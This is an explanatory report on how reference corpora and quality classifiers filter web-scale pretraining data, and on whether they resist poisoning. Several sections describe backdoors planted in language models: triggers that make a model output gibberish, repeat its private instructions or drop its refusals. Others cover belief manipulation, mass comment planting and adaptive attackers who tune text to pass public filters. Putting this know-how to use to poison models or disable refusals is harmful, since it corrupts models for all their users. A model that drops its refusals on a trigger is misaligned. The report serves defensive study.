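# Curated reference corpora as trust anchors for filtering web-scale pretraining data

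## How web pages become training data and how attackers can reach it

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn by predicting the next word across trillions of words of text, most of it from public web pages. Anyone can publish a web page, and pages range from encyclopedia articles to spam, so developers filter them before training. One common method starts with a small collection of text that the developers consider good, such as Wikipedia, books or well-answered questions. Software scores every web page by how closely it resembles that collection, and the developers keep the pages that score well.

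The small collection is a *reference corpus*, and the raw crawled text that developers select from is the *web pool*. A reference corpus acts as a *trust anchor* when developers trust it and judge other text by it. Developers filter this way to get better models for their computing budget, but the method also bears on security, because people can put text on the web to corrupt the models that later train on it. Can a reference corpus protect a model from such text, or does it only favour pages written in a certain style?

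### From crawl to training set

The web pool usually comes from Common Crawl, a nonprofit that has archived web pages since 2008 and releases a new crawl roughly every month. By late 2023 the archive held around 250 billion pages (Albalak, Elazar and colleagues, *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models*, 2024). The October 2026 crawl alone holds 2.16 billion pages, or 371 tebibytes of uncompressed content, according to Common Crawl's blog. Much of each crawl is new. Of the 2.14 billion pages in the August 2026 crawl, 0.7 billion came from addresses that no earlier crawl had visited (Common Crawl, *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available*, 2026).

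Crawled pages pass through a *curation pipeline*, a sequence of filters, before any of them enter the training set. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, documents one such pipeline in enough detail to follow a single page through it. Suppose a hobbyist writes a post about adjusting bicycle brakes and a few readers comment below it.

The crawler saves the page's HTML, the code that a web server sends to a browser. The program Resiliparse extracts the text and removes menus, footers and other boilerplate. Rules that ignore meaning then drop a page if its address is on a list of spam and adult sites, if it is very short or very long, if it has too many symbols, or if it repeats itself heavily. Next, a small classifier identifies the language, and the pipeline drops pages without English text. (Other developers identify the language first.) The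 brake post easily passes all these filters.

The pipeline then removes duplicates, starting with exact copies, which it finds by computing a fingerprint of each document's text. It uses a technique named MinHash to find near-copies, such as one article under two different site headers, and keeps only the version with the latest crawl date. Finally, it searches within documents for passages of 500 bytes or more that also occur elsewhere and deletes the repeats. Keeping the latest near-copy favors fresh text, but somebody who republishes a popular article with one altered sentence could, in principle, displace the original.

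Finally, a model called a *quality classifier* scores each remaining page. The Olmo developers sort pages into 24 topics and, within each topic, into 20 tiers by score. They leave out the lowest tiers and repeat the highest ones, up to seven times. A corrupt page that scored high enough would therefore be repeated too.

| Stage in *Olmo 3* | Web documents left | Share of the starting pool |
|---|---|---|
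| Extracted text from 104 crawls | 252.6 billion | 100% |
| After rules and language identification | 38.8 billion | 15% |
| After removal of exact copies | 12.8 billion | 5.1% |
| After removal of near-copies | 9.8 billion | 3.9% |
| After deletion of repeated passages | 9.7 billion | 3.8% |
| In the final training mix | 3.15 billion | 1.2% |

The last drop reflects the quality scores, but also the balance of topics and a budget of about six trillion tokens (a token is a word or part of one).

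Another much-used dataset, DCLM-Baseline, is about as selective. Li, Fang and colleagues (2024) built it in *DataComp-LM*, a public testbed for data selection whose pool is all of Common Crawl up to the end of 2022, some 200 billion documents and 240 trillion tokens. After applying rules and removing duplicates, they kept the top tenth of pages by quality score, which came to 3.8 trillion tokens, or 1.6 percent of the pool. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, ran the same code on a small random sample and kept 2.1 percent. The full set of rules had already cut the sample to 13 percent, so the crude early stages remove most of the data.

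The strictness of filtering varies by developer and by the subject of the page. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a current production pipeline. The company started with 245 billion raw pages and had 97 billion left after removing exact copies. It processed the non-English pages separately. The remaining pages held 111 trillion tokens, of which 9.7 trillion, or about 9 percent, passed every later filter. Reflection found that the usual rules would have removed 80 to 88 percent of the technical text it wanted to keep, so it wrote separate filters for mathematics, code, science and general English. It applies no quality classifier to mathematical pages. An attacker's chances of getting a page through such a pipeline therefore depend partly on the page's topic.

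### Why a small collection is useful

Developers trust Wikipedia, but it is far too small to be their only training data. English Wikipedia and Wikibooks together supply 3.69 billion of the 9.31 trillion tokens in the *Olmo 3* pool, about 0.04 percent. Filling the training budget from that source alone would require repeating it some 1,600 times, whereas the Olmo developers avoid repeating any source more than about four to seven times.

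A small reference corpus can still be used to filter a much larger collection of web pages. Albalak and colleagues divide every selection method into a utility function, which assigns each document a number, and a selection mechanism, which uses that number to decide whether to keep the document. For example, the utility function might estimate the likelihood that a document is a Wikipedia article, and the selection mechanism might keep everything above 0.9. The reference corpus is used only in the utility function, so it doesn't have to supply any training documents, and a few hundred thousand examples are enough to fit a simple classifier.

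The reference corpus still has a large influence. Li and colleagues compared several, among them Wikipedia, a mix of Wikipedia with books and linked web pages, and a set of instructions and answers combined with popular explanations from the forum Reddit. The choice of corpus changed which tenth of the web the model was trained on, and therefore its test results. When they instead added trusted sources such as Wikipedia and books directly to the training data, results improved for weaker selections of the web but got slightly worse for DCLM-Baseline. With a good filter, then, the trusted text was more useful for selecting other text than as training data. Any security benefit would also have to come through the filter's scores.

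### Four aims of poisoning

*Poisoning* means planting documents to change how a model trained on them behaves. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) tested four attacks, each with a different aim, by training models from scratch on text they had poisoned. Three of the attacks install a *backdoor*, which is unwanted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, such as an odd string of characters.

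The simplest backdoor makes the model produce garbled output. The planted documents imitate chats in which the user's message contains the trigger and the assistant replies with random characters. A publisher might want this backdoor, because hiding the trigger in its articles would prevent a chatbot that looked one up from paraphrasing it. A second backdoor makes the model repeat its instructions. If the owner of a recipe assistant has privately told it to suggest seasonal vegetables first, a user who types the trigger gets that instruction back word for word. The third backdoor switches off the model's refusals. A chatbot that normally declines to write an insulting birthday poem writes one when the request contains the trigger, and attackers would use the same backdoor for more harmful requests.

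*Belief manipulation* needs no trigger. The planted text makes a model favour a chosen claim, product or group whenever the subject comes up. Zhang, Rando and colleagues trained models to prefer one printer brand to another and to get facts wrong. When asked whether Texas is larger than California, one of their models answered that Texas was slightly smaller and made up areas in square miles for both.

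A backdoor is hard to find by testing the finished model, since the model poisoned to produce gibberish behaved like a clean one whenever the trigger was absent. Belief manipulation can be seen without a trigger, but it affects every user who asks about the topic, and nobody may think to check that particular belief. It is probably also harder to filter out of the training data, because a short, grammatical paragraph praising a printer looks more ordinary than a document full of random characters. Such a paragraph is therefore the harder test of whether similarity to a reference corpus offers any protection.

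### What the attacker can and cannot do

Security researchers state their assumptions about an attacker in a *threat model*. For web text, a suitable threat model gives the attacker only modest abilities. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) assume that the attacker can use the web as any visitor or site owner does, and so can publish text. The attacker has no access to the developer's code, machines, data or model, and does not know which pages the crawler will visit. Zhang, Rando and colleagues also assume that the attacker controls neither the order in which the model sees the documents nor the later training that turns it into a chatbot. However, they start with poison that already makes up a fixed share of the training data, usually 0.1 percent, so they do not address how it got past the pipeline.

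The most important assumption here is how much the attacker knows about the filter. Some attackers will know nothing about it, while an *adaptive attacker* knows the filter and writes text to pass it. Graf and colleagues let their attacker run any public filtering tool. This is realistic for open projects because the Olmo developers have released their quality classifier, so anyone can score a draft, revise it and score it again. Reflection trained its classifier in-house, so an attacker would have to guess how it works or practise on a public substitute.

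Graf and colleagues then measured how much such an attacker could get into a training set through the comment sections of other people's websites. They scanned 181,857 pages from a late-2025 crawl and found comment sections on 3.4 percent of them. In the crawled copies, not on the live sites, they replaced real comments with planted questions and answers averaging about 37 words, then ran the pages through the tools behind *Olmo 3*. Text extraction kept 72 percent of the planted comments. After all the filters, an attempt on a random page had about a 0.13 percent chance of reaching the training set.

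That is low, but automated commenting software can try many pages. An attacker who wants 250 poisoned documents in the training set, a number that sufficed for a backdoor in an earlier experiment, would have to try about 190,000. WordPress, the software behind 85 percent of the pages with comments, accepted anonymous comments from a script when the team tested it on its own machines. Real sites may block such scripts in ways that don't show up in a saved page, so the attacker may need more attempts than this. Removing duplicates would not necessarily stop the attack, because a 37-word comment is about 200 bytes long and the *Olmo 3* procedure deletes only repeated passages of at least 500 bytes.

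Graf and colleagues also considered paid advertisements, which likewise place a stranger's words on thousands of sites, but the text of these advertisements never reaches Common Crawl's archive. Advertisements load through scripts that run in the reader's browser, and Common Crawl saves the page before any script runs.

In January 2026, a project named Poison Fountain began offering website owners an endless supply of faulty text and code to serve to crawlers. *Engineers Deploy "Poison Fountain" That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems* (Landymore, 2026) quotes the project's website: "we want to inflict damage on machine intelligence systems". Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Anti-AI in the Wild*, traced the output of Poison Fountain and of two tarpits, programs that trap crawlers in an endless maze of generated pages. They found 564 distinct documents from such sources in Common Crawl.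 One page from the tarpit Nepenthes also entered FineWeb, a public training dataset, which is hardly an attack but shows that such pages can reach training data.

### Poison and ordinary junk

Most bad text on the web is *junk*, such as broken pages, keyword lists, machine-made filler and honest mistakes, which nobody optimised to change a model. *Poison* is text that somebody chose for its effect on training. Tarpit output falls somewhere between the two, because its makers are hostile to crawlers but mainly want to waste the crawlers' time.

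Models tolerate junk data well. Mohri and colleagues took a sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl and added documents whose words they had shuffled into random order. The additions hurt a small model, but a model with 330 million parameters, given enough training, performed better with most of them than without them, presumably because words such as "France" and "Paris" still appeared together. Random strings of letters also did less damage to larger models. Mohri and colleagues suggest that false content that looks identical to high-quality text could do harm, but they did not find large amounts of it in Common Crawl. These results are reassuring about average quality but are weak evidence about attacks, which can work with a few hundred documents.

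Developers built their filters to remove junk. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues point out that a typical pipeline relies on a document's surface quality reflecting its content. The pipeline also scores whole documents, so a planted comment gets the same score as the rest of the page. The brake post from the earlier example might score well for its clear explanation and bring a paragraph about printers into the training set with it.

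Deleting 98 percent of the web pool doesn't help much either. Suppose that 1,000 documents in a million are poisoned and that the filter keeps 2 percent of everything. The training set then has 20,000 documents, 20 of them poisoned, which is still one in a thousand. The poisoned share falls only if the filter's *retention rate*, the share of a given kind of document that it keeps, is lower for poison than for clean text. If the filter scores the attacker's fluent prose higher than the average web page and keeps 10 percent of it, the poisoned share rises fivefold. The number of poisoned documents still drops to 20 in the first case and 100 in the second. This matters for attacks that need a fixed number of documents, but an attacker can make up the loss by publishing more.

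## Quality classifiers trained on reference corpora

In most open pipelines, a quality classifier trained to distinguish reference text from ordinary web text determines whether poisoned pages score lower than clean ones.

### How fastText scores a page

Developers train the classifier on positive examples from the reference corpus and negative examples from the web pool. For DCLM-Baseline, Li and colleagues used about 400,000 documents, half positive and half negative. The negative examples are a random sample of web pages. Nobody checks that they are bad, and some are excellent, so the classifier learns what distinguishes the reference corpus from the average page.

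The usual classifier is fastText, an open-source program fast enough to score billions of pages on ordinary processors. It splits a page into words and, in many quality filters, pairs of neighbouring words. It learns a list of numbers for each word and pair, but because there are only two classes, each list has the same effect as a single weight. The weight tends to be positive if the word or pair is more common in the reference corpus and negative if it is more common in the web pool.

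To score a new page, fastText averages the weights of all the page's words and word pairs. It then turns the average, *a*, into a score between 0 and 1 with the logistic function, 1/(1 + e⁻ᵃ). An average of 0 gives a score of 0.5, and an average of 2.2 gives 0.9. The developers choose a cut-off and keep the pages that score above it.

Because fastText averages over the whole page, short insertions have little effect on the score. Graf and colleagues planted comments averaging 37 words, which is less than 4 percent of a 1,000-word page. Word order also has little effect. "Texas is larger than California" and "California is larger than Texas" contain the same five words and share two of their four pairs of adjacent words, so fastText will probably give the true and the false sentence similar scores.

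Some developers replace the word weights with an *embedding*, a list of numbers that a larger pretrained model produces to represent a text's meaning. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues, 2025) represents each document by 384 such numbers and fits a simple classifier to them. Embeddings can capture some word order and context, but producing them for every page takes more computation.

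### What an ideal classifier measures

If the classifier is perfect, its score for a given kind of document is the fraction of such documents in the training examples that come from the reference corpus. Suppose the training examples contain equal numbers of reference documents and web pages, and one kind of document makes up 3 in 1,000 of the reference documents but only 1 in 1,000 of the web pages. Three out of four such documents in the training examples then come from the reference corpus, so the classifier gives this kind of document a score of 0.75.

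In general, write p(ref) for the probability of a document under the reference corpus and p(web) for its probability under the web pool. The ideal score is p(ref) / (p(ref) + p(web)). The *density ratio*, *r*, is p(ref) divided by p(web), and dividing the top and bottom of the formula by p(web) gives

score = r / (1 + r).

A score of 0.5 therefore means that a document is equally probable under both, 0.9 means that it is 9 times as probable under the reference corpus, and 0.99 means 99 times. Nait Saada and colleagues point out that the score always rises with *r*, so ranking documents by score gives the same order as ranking them by density ratio.

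A page can score high because its kind is rare on the web, even if that kind is also uncommon in the reference corpus. Suppose one kind of page makes up 1 percent of both the reference corpus and the web pool, and another makes up 0.1 percent of the reference corpus and 0.001 percent of the web pool. The ratio of reference share to web share is 1 for the first kind and 100 for the second, so pages of the second kind rank far higher, even though the first kind is ten times as common in the reference corpus.

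Real classifiers only approximate this ratio. They are least reliable on text that is rare in both sets of examples, such as a page containing a trigger string an attacker has just invented. Neither set contains the string, so the score depends mostly on the familiar words around it.

### Turning scores into decisions

OpenAI used a classifier of this type for GPT-3, which it introduced in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020). It trained the classifier with Wikipedia, books and WebText (pages that Reddit users had linked to) as positive examples and unfiltered Common Crawl as negative examples. The classifier used logistic regression on word counts instead of fastText.

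OpenAI used a random cut-off rather than a fixed one. For each page, its code used the software library NumPy to draw a random number from a Pareto distribution with shape 9, which yields many small values and a few large ones, and kept the page if the number exceeded 1 minus the page's score. According to NumPy's documentation, the function draws from the Lomax distribution, a shifted Pareto distribution that starts at 0. With a classical Pareto distribution, which starts at 1, every draw would exceed the threshold and the filter would keep every page.

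For that version, the probability that a draw exceeds *t* is 1/(1 + t)⁹. Substituting 1 minus the score, *s*, for *t* gives

P(keep) = 1/(2 − s)⁹.

The developers of *The Pile* (2021), an 800-gigabyte public dataset, used the same rule with shape 3, which is much more lenient.

| Score | Density ratio, if the classifier is ideal | Kept with shape 9 (GPT-3) | Kept with shape 3 (*The Pile*) |
|---|---|---|---|
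| 0 | 0 | 0.2% | 12.5% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 2.6% | 30% |
| 0.9 | 9 | 42% | 75% |
| 0.99 | 99 | 91% | 97% |

A shape parameter of 3 kept 24 percent of the Common Crawl sample for *The Pile*, and a value of 9 would have kept 6 percent. *The Pile*'s developers chose 3 because it left them with the amount of text they needed. OpenAI chose 9 to match the scores its classifier gave to WebText. It wanted to keep mostly high-scoring pages while still admitting some unusual ones.

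Random selection can let through even the lowest-scoring page. Suppose an attacker needs 250 documents in the training set and the quality filter is the only obstacle. Under GPT-3's rule, the attacker would need about 128,000 pages if they all scored 0, but only about 590 if they all scored 0.9. A fixed cut-off would stop every page that scored 0 and let through every page that scored above it. It therefore works better than random selection against a careless attacker, but worse against an adaptive one who can check the scores beforehand.

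GPT-3's rule also depends on the exact scores, which change with the proportions of positive and negative training examples. The formula r/(1 + r) assumes equal numbers of each, and *Simulation-Based Inference and Unbinned Asimov Construction with Hybrid Neural Density Estimation* (2026), which uses the same identity for a different purpose, notes that other proportions require a correction. *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022) shows how the numbers can differ even when the amounts of text are equal. It rebuilt GPT-3's classifier to study which newspapers the filter favoured, using 240 million words each from the reference corpora and Common Crawl. The classifier labelled 91.7 percent of test documents correctly, but the test set contained 72,000 web pages and only 33,000 reference documents because the web pages were shorter.

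If the training examples had the same proportions, an ideal classifier would assign a score of 0.31 instead of 0.5 to a page that was equally probable under both distributions. GPT-3's rule would then keep 0.9 percent of such pages instead of 2.6 percent. A rule that keeps the top-scoring tenth of pages would still keep the same pages, because their order wouldn't change.

Importance resampling tries to make the selected pages as a whole resemble the reference corpus, which neither rule does. It draws pages in proportion to their density ratios.

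### From encyclopedias to chat answers

Wikipedia was the most common early reference. *AboutMe* (2024), a study of how filters treat different websites, lists the references that several developers used. Google's PaLM, like GPT-3, included Wikipedia among its references. Meta's LLaMA used pages that Wikipedia articles cite as sources, and kept or dropped each web page based on the classifier's label. The open dataset RedPajama used the same reference but sampled pages according to their scores. Cited pages carry a weaker endorsement than encyclopedia articles, but they cover a wider range of styles because editors cite news reports, official documents and personal sites.

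Facebook researchers' CCNet pipeline uses Wikipedia without negative examples. It trains a simple language model on Wikipedia and measures how well the model predicts each web page, using *perplexity*, the inverse of the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gives to each successive word. If that mean is 1 in 200, the perplexity is 200. Pages with low perplexity read more like Wikipedia.

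Perplexity filtering ranks pages by p(ref) alone, adjusted for length, whereas a classifier also uses p(web). A dull page made of common phrases can therefore rank high under perplexity filtering even if the web is full of similar pages. Li and colleagues tested both methods by training models with about a billion parameters. Their main score averages 22 tests, with random guessing set at 0 and perfect answers at 100. The model scored 27.5 without a quality filter, 29.0 with perplexity filtering and 30.2 with their best fastText classifier.

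Li and colleagues compared reference corpora by changing only the classifier's positive examples. Each time, they kept the top-scoring tenth of the same cleaned web pool and trained a 7-billion-parameter model on about 138 billion tokens. The differences in test results therefore came from the choice of reference corpus.

| Reference corpus | Average test score |
|---|---|
| OpenHermes 2.5 and ELI5 | 41.0 |
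| Mix resembling GPT-3's: Wikipedia, books and linked pages | 37.5 |
| Wikipedia | 35.7 |
| Pages linked from Reddit | 34.7 |

OpenHermes 2.5 is a collection of instructions and answers, most of them written by OpenAI's GPT-4. ELI5, short for "Explain Like I'm Five", is a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. As reference data for the classifier, the two combined beat Wikipedia by 5.3 points. The cut-off had a smaller effect. Keeping the top fifth of pages instead of the top tenth lowered the winning score by 2.3 points, from 41.0 to 38.7.

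This result complicates the idea of a trust anchor. Wikipedia has editors, citations and a public history of every change, which are reasons to trust it regardless of its use in language models. Machine-written answers and popular forum posts have much weaker safeguards against error, yet they were a better reference for Li and colleagues' purpose. Developers who follow the test results will choose text that helps a classifier find useful pages, even if its origin is harder to vouch for.

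The Allen Institute for AI kept both of DCLM's references for Dolma 3, the dataset behind *Olmo 3*, and added UltraChat, a set of synthetic conversations, and WildChat, a collection of conversations between real users and ChatGPT. The negative examples were 30 gigabytes of web text that had already passed DCLM's rules and duplicate removal. The classifier therefore learns to distinguish the reference text from fairly clean pages, and earlier stages have to remove the worst junk.

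### Learning from a model's grades

A later type of filter uses a language model's grades instead of a reference corpus. FineWeb-Edu used Meta's Llama 3 to grade about 460,000 web pages from 0 to 5 for educational value. Running such a large model on every page in the web pool would have been too expensive, so a small model was trained to predict the grades from embeddings. The small model was then applied to the whole FineWeb dataset, and keeping only pages with a grade of at least 3 reduced it from 15 trillion tokens to 1.3 trillion.

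*Train a Unified Multimodal Data Quality Classifier with Synthetic Data* (2025) reports that Llama 3's training data went through a similar process, with Llama 2 supplying the grades. Nvidia's Nemotron-CC dataset combines three classifiers. Two were trained on grades from different language models, and the third is DCLM's fastText classifier. Each page gets the highest of its three scores. This keeps good pages that one classifier scores too low, but it also means an attacker's page needs a high score from only one of them.

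A FineWeb-Edu score predicts the grade that Llama 3 would give a page, so the density ratio no longer explains it. The trust anchor is Llama 3's judgement together with the written grading instructions. A language model can assess a page's claims as well as its vocabulary, and might detect an error such as the claim that California is larger than Texas. The small model that scores the full web pool may not learn to do this, however, especially if few of the graded examples contain well-written falsehoods.

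The *Beam Model Technical Report* shows that small classifiers trained on the same labels can differ in how well they reproduce a stronger model's judgments. Reflection used a strong language model as a judge, prompting it to label several hundred thousand documents as keep or drop. It then trained two classifiers on those labels, one with fastText and one with a small in-house model. Given a random page that the judge kept and a random page that it dropped, the in-house model ranked the kept page higher 95 percent of the time and fastText did so 85 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

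On the same test, DCLM's classifier reached 60 percent and FineWeb-Edu's 66 percent. Reflection's judge defined the right answers, and the two older classifiers had learned different definitions of quality. Their low scores therefore show that developers disagree widely about which pages are good, but they don't prove that the older classifiers are bad.

Reflection also hand-picked a small set of difficult pages, including well-written documents on taboo subjects. On this set, its in-house classifier ranked good pages above bad ones 91 percent of the time, compared with 75 percent for its fastText classifier, 65 percent for DCLM's and 52 percent for FineWeb-Edu's, which is hardly better than guessing. Good writing can apparently mislead a classifier into favoring pages that its developers would reject, although labels from a careful judge reduce the problem.

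### Topics, languages and tested references

Recent pipelines no longer apply one quality cut-off to the whole web. The Olmo developers rank pages within each topic, so the same score might put a page near the top of a topic where most pages have little substance, but in the bottom half of science pages.

The developers then draw a curve for each topic that sets how many copies of a page enter the training set at each quality level. In one example from *Olmo 3*, the curve drops the bottom 40 percent of pages and repeats the top 5 percent seven times. The curve's average height determines how much text the topic supplies, so an average of 2 yields twice as many tokens as the topic's pool contains.

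The developers set these averages after training many small models on different mixtures of topics. The best mixture contained much more science and software than the web does, so the pipeline has to keep more of the pages on those topics or repeat them more often. An attacker's page about software could therefore pass with a lower score from the same classifier than a page on a topic the developers want less of.

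The best quality threshold may also be lower for larger models. Reflection's small experiments got the best results from the top three of its twenty quality tiers, while its largest experiments favoured the top six. Its final training run was much larger, so it kept nine tiers, or 45 percent of the English web text that had survived the earlier filters. *An Empirical Exploration in Quality Filtering of Text Data* (2021) had already tested GPT-3's rule at different strictness levels on models with 1.3 billion parameters and found that very aggressive filtering could make them worse. The filter that gives the best performance is therefore often not the strictest one available.

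Reference text is often scarce in languages other than English. Turki, Sabolčec and colleagues (2026) tried to solve this by pooling languages in *Toward Cross-Lingual Quality Classifiers for Multilingual Pretraining Data Selection*. For each language, they drew up to 100,000 positive examples from exam questions, conversations, synthetic instructions and text based on Wikipedia, and added an equal number of random web pages for comparison. A multilingual model turned each document into an embedding, and a small neural network learned to separate the two groups.

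They then trained models with a billion parameters on the selected text. Average accuracy in Spanish rose from 36.4 percent without filtering to 37.5 percent with a Spanish-only classifier and 38.6 percent with the multilingual one. The gains in Chinese were similar. Part of the improvement may come from choosing pages that resemble the tests, because the positive examples included two collections of exam questions, and versions of both were among the tests.

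A classifier trained only on Nordic languages ranked French pages much as a French classifier did, and the model trained on its selection did slightly better on average. The classifier may have found a general sign of quality, but Turki and colleagues could not rule out the simpler explanation that it had learned formatting patterns, such as the layout of instructions and answers, that are the same in every language.

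They also tried using negative examples that an earlier classifier had placed between the 50th and 75th percentiles, rather than random pages. These pages were typically fluent but not very useful, so the new classifier had to rely on more than fluency, and results improved in French and Spanish. A security team could presumably do something similar with examples of poison, although the resulting classifier might detect only the kinds of poison in its training data.

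MiniCPM4, a 2025 report on the Chinese model of the same name, tests candidate reference texts before using them to train a classifier. It continues training a partly trained one-billion-parameter model on 10 billion tokens, 30 percent of them from the candidate. If the model improves more than it does on the usual mixture, the candidate is used as positive examples for the classifier. Each test takes about 110 GPU hours, compared with 1,200 for training a similar model from scratch on 100 billion tokens. The successful candidates included OpenHermes, ELI5, textbooks and highly graded web pages.

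This replaces the developers' intuition about good text with a measurement, but the measurement covers only ordinary performance. A reference text containing a backdoor would probably pass, because ordinary tests don't include the trigger.

### What developers claim for the filters

Developers justify these filters mainly by model performance. OpenAI filtered GPT-3's data to raise its average quality. Li and colleagues reported that a 7-billion-parameter model trained on their filtered data beat the best earlier open-data model by 6.6 percentage points on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, while using 40 percent less compute. According to Turki and colleagues, a model trained on FineWeb-Edu matched one trained on 350 billion unfiltered tokens while using a tenth as many. MiniCPM4 matched Qwen3-8B, a competitor of similar size, with 8 trillion training tokens instead of 36 trillion, though its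 developers also improved other parts of its training.

Reflection's comparison isolates the classifier's effect better. Reflection sorted the same English web text with different classifiers, used the same schedule for repeating high-scoring pages, and trained models of several sizes. Training with DCLM's classifier would have needed 1.35 times as much computing to predict general web text as well as training with Reflection's own. That difference saves a lot of money on a training run that costs millions of dollars, which explains why companies invest in these filters whether or not they stop attacks.

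None of these developers presents the quality score as protection against deliberate poisoning. They compare classifiers by test results, prediction accuracy or agreement with a judge, and they do not report how many planted documents get through when they describe their filters. Reflection calls its hand-picked set of difficult pages adversarial, but it chose those pages to expose the classifier's mistakes, and no attacker wrote them to pass the classifier.

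## Importance resampling towards a reference corpus

The pages that pass a cut-off may all resemble one small part of the reference corpus. Importance resampling tries to solve this problem. Xie, Santurkar and colleagues (2023) adapted this older statistical technique to language model training data in *Data Selection for Language Models via Importance Resampling*, and called their method DSIR. Its formulas are simple enough to show exactly which differences between pages it can detect.

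### From a page to a weight

DSIR starts by turning each document into a list of counts. It converts the text to lower case and lists every word and every pair of neighbouring words, so "Alice is eating" becomes "alice", "is", "eating", "alice is" and "is eating". A hash function, which maps any string to a number in a fixed but arbitrary way, assigns each item to one of 10,000 buckets. DSIR keeps only the number of items in each bucket. These counts are the document's *hashed n-gram features* (an n-gram is a run of *n* words). English has far more than 10,000 words and pairs, so many unrelated items share a bucket.

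Next, DSIR builds two frequency tables by counting, one from a sample of the reference corpus and one from a sample of the web pool. Write f₁ for the share of reference items that fall into bucket 1, g₁ for the share of web items that do, and z₁ for the number of the page's own items in that bucket. DSIR treats every item as an independent draw from a table, so the page's probability under the reference corpus is

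p(ref) = f₁^z₁ × f₂^z₂ × … × f₁₀₀₀₀^z₁₀₀₀₀

and p(web) is the same product with *g* in place of *f*. The page's weight is the density ratio p(ref)/p(web), which a classifier estimates only indirectly:

w = (f₁/g₁)^z₁ × (f₂/g₂)^z₂ × … × (f₁₀₀₀₀/g₁₀₀₀₀)^z₁₀₀₀₀.

Finally, DSIR draws as many documents as the developer wants, without replacement, with probabilities proportional to their weights. To do this, it adds random noise from a Gumbel distribution to the logarithm of each weight and keeps the documents with the highest totals, which is equivalent to drawing them one at a time.

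Suppose there were only three buckets, holding 60, 30 and 10 percent of the items in the reference corpus and 30, 30 and 40 percent of those in the web pool. The ratios f/g are then 2, 1 and ¼. A three-word page has five items: three words and two pairs.

| Page | Items in buckets 1, 2 and 3 | Weight | Chance of being drawn first |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3, 1, 1 | 2³ × 1 × ¼ = 2 | 64% |
| B | 2, 2, 1 | 2² × 1² × ¼ = 1 | 32% |
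| C | 1, 2, 2 | 2 × 1² × (¼)² = ⅛ | 4% |

The weights add up to 3.125, so page A's chance of being drawn first is 2/3.125, or 64 percent. If DSIR draws A first, the remaining weights add up to 1.125, and B's chance of being drawn second is 1/1.125, or 89 percent.

A page's length affects its weight because the ratios multiply. Doubling the number of items in every bucket would lower page C's weight from 1/8 to 1/64 and raise page A's from 2 to 4. Neither page's fastText score would change, because that score is an average.

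### Matching the whole instead of taking the top

Xie and colleagues use coin flips to explain how resampling differs from a cut-off. The pool contains flips of a biased coin, 90 percent heads, and the developer wants ten flips that look like those of a fair coin. Each head has a weight of 0.5/0.9, or 0.56, and each tail a weight of 0.5/0.1, or 5. A cut-off that keeps the ten highest weights returns ten tails, which don't look like fair flips either. Resampling draws flips at random in proportion to their weights. Heads are nine times as common as tails in the pool but have a ninth of the weight, so each side gets half the draws on average.

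The same cancellation works for any feature. If a kind of page makes up a share p(web) of the pool and has weight p(ref)/p(web), its share of the draws is the product, p(ref). Xie and colleagues prove that, with correct weights, the features of the selected documents follow the reference distribution as the pool grows without limit. GPT-3's random rule decides on each page separately and gives no guarantee about the resulting mix.

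The guarantee holds only if the pool is much larger than the selection. In Xie and colleagues' simulation, the ten selected flips split 44% to 56% on average with a pool of 100, 47% to 53% with a pool of 200, and evenly with a pool of 500. A pool of 100 has only ten tails, and each tail drawn leaves fewer to draw from. Keeping 95 of the 100 flips would yield at least 85 heads, whatever the weights.

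DSIR's weights are probably far too extreme for long pages, because it multiplies the ratios of the words on a page as if the words were independent, which they are not. A 500-word page has 999 items. If its ratios are on average 2 percent higher than another page's, its weight is 1.02⁹⁹⁹, or nearly 400 million, times as large. With differences this large, the random draw will often pick much the same pages as a cut-off would.

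### The original results

Xie and colleagues selected data from the Pile, most of which was already fairly clean. In a speed test, DSIR chose 100 million documents from it in 4.5 hours on one 96-core machine. For the other experiments, they split the Pile into about 1.7 billion passages of 128 words. Their models were small by current standards and were trained to fill in missing words instead of predicting the next one.

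The main general-purpose experiment used Wikipedia and books as the reference corpus. Xie and colleagues took 96 percent of the selected passages from other sources so that DSIR wouldn't simply pick Wikipedia and books out of the Pile. They trained a model from scratch on each selection and tested it on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks. DSIR's model averaged 82.3, against 80.3 for random selection and 79.9 for a filter like GPT-3's. Keeping the passages with the highest DSIR weights, without the random draw, gave 81.4, so resampling helped on these short passages. Xie and colleagues suspect that the GPT-3-style filter did badly because the Pile's developers had already used a similar one.

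Xie and colleagues also tested DSIR with narrower reference corpora. For each of eight datasets of scientific papers, news and reviews, they used the unlabelled text as the reference and continued training an existing model on the passages DSIR selected. The average F1 score, which penalises both missed cases and false alarms, was 83.8, compared with 82.6 for random selection and 83.5 for collections that experts had assembled by hand. Replacing the frequency tables with a fastText classifier, while still resampling, gave 83.2.

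To explain these results, Xie and colleagues proposed a measure called *KL reduction*. It uses the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of frequencies is from another. For the reference frequencies *f* and the frequencies *s* of some selection, the divergence is

KL = f₁ log(f₁/s₁) + f₂ log(f₂/s₂) + …

KL reduction is the divergence for a random selection minus the divergence for the selection under test. In the three-bucket example, a random selection has the web pool's frequencies, and its divergence is 0.28 with natural logarithms. A selection with frequencies of 50, 30 and 20 percent would have a divergence of 0.04, a reduction of 0.24. Developers can compute KL reduction without training a model, and across eight selection methods its average correlated with average F1 at r = 0.82. But eight methods is a small sample, and the reference text came from the same datasets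 as the tests, so the correlation mostly shows that word overlap with a test improves scores on that test.

The choice of reference mattered more than the choice of method. Xie and colleagues tested the data selected for each dataset on all the other datasets. The worst selection for each dataset lowered F1 by 6 percent on average, and by 30 percent for a dataset of partisan news. Data selected for computer-science papers transferred best, perhaps because it came from the widest range of sources, while data selected for product and film reviews transferred badly.

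### What later comparisons found

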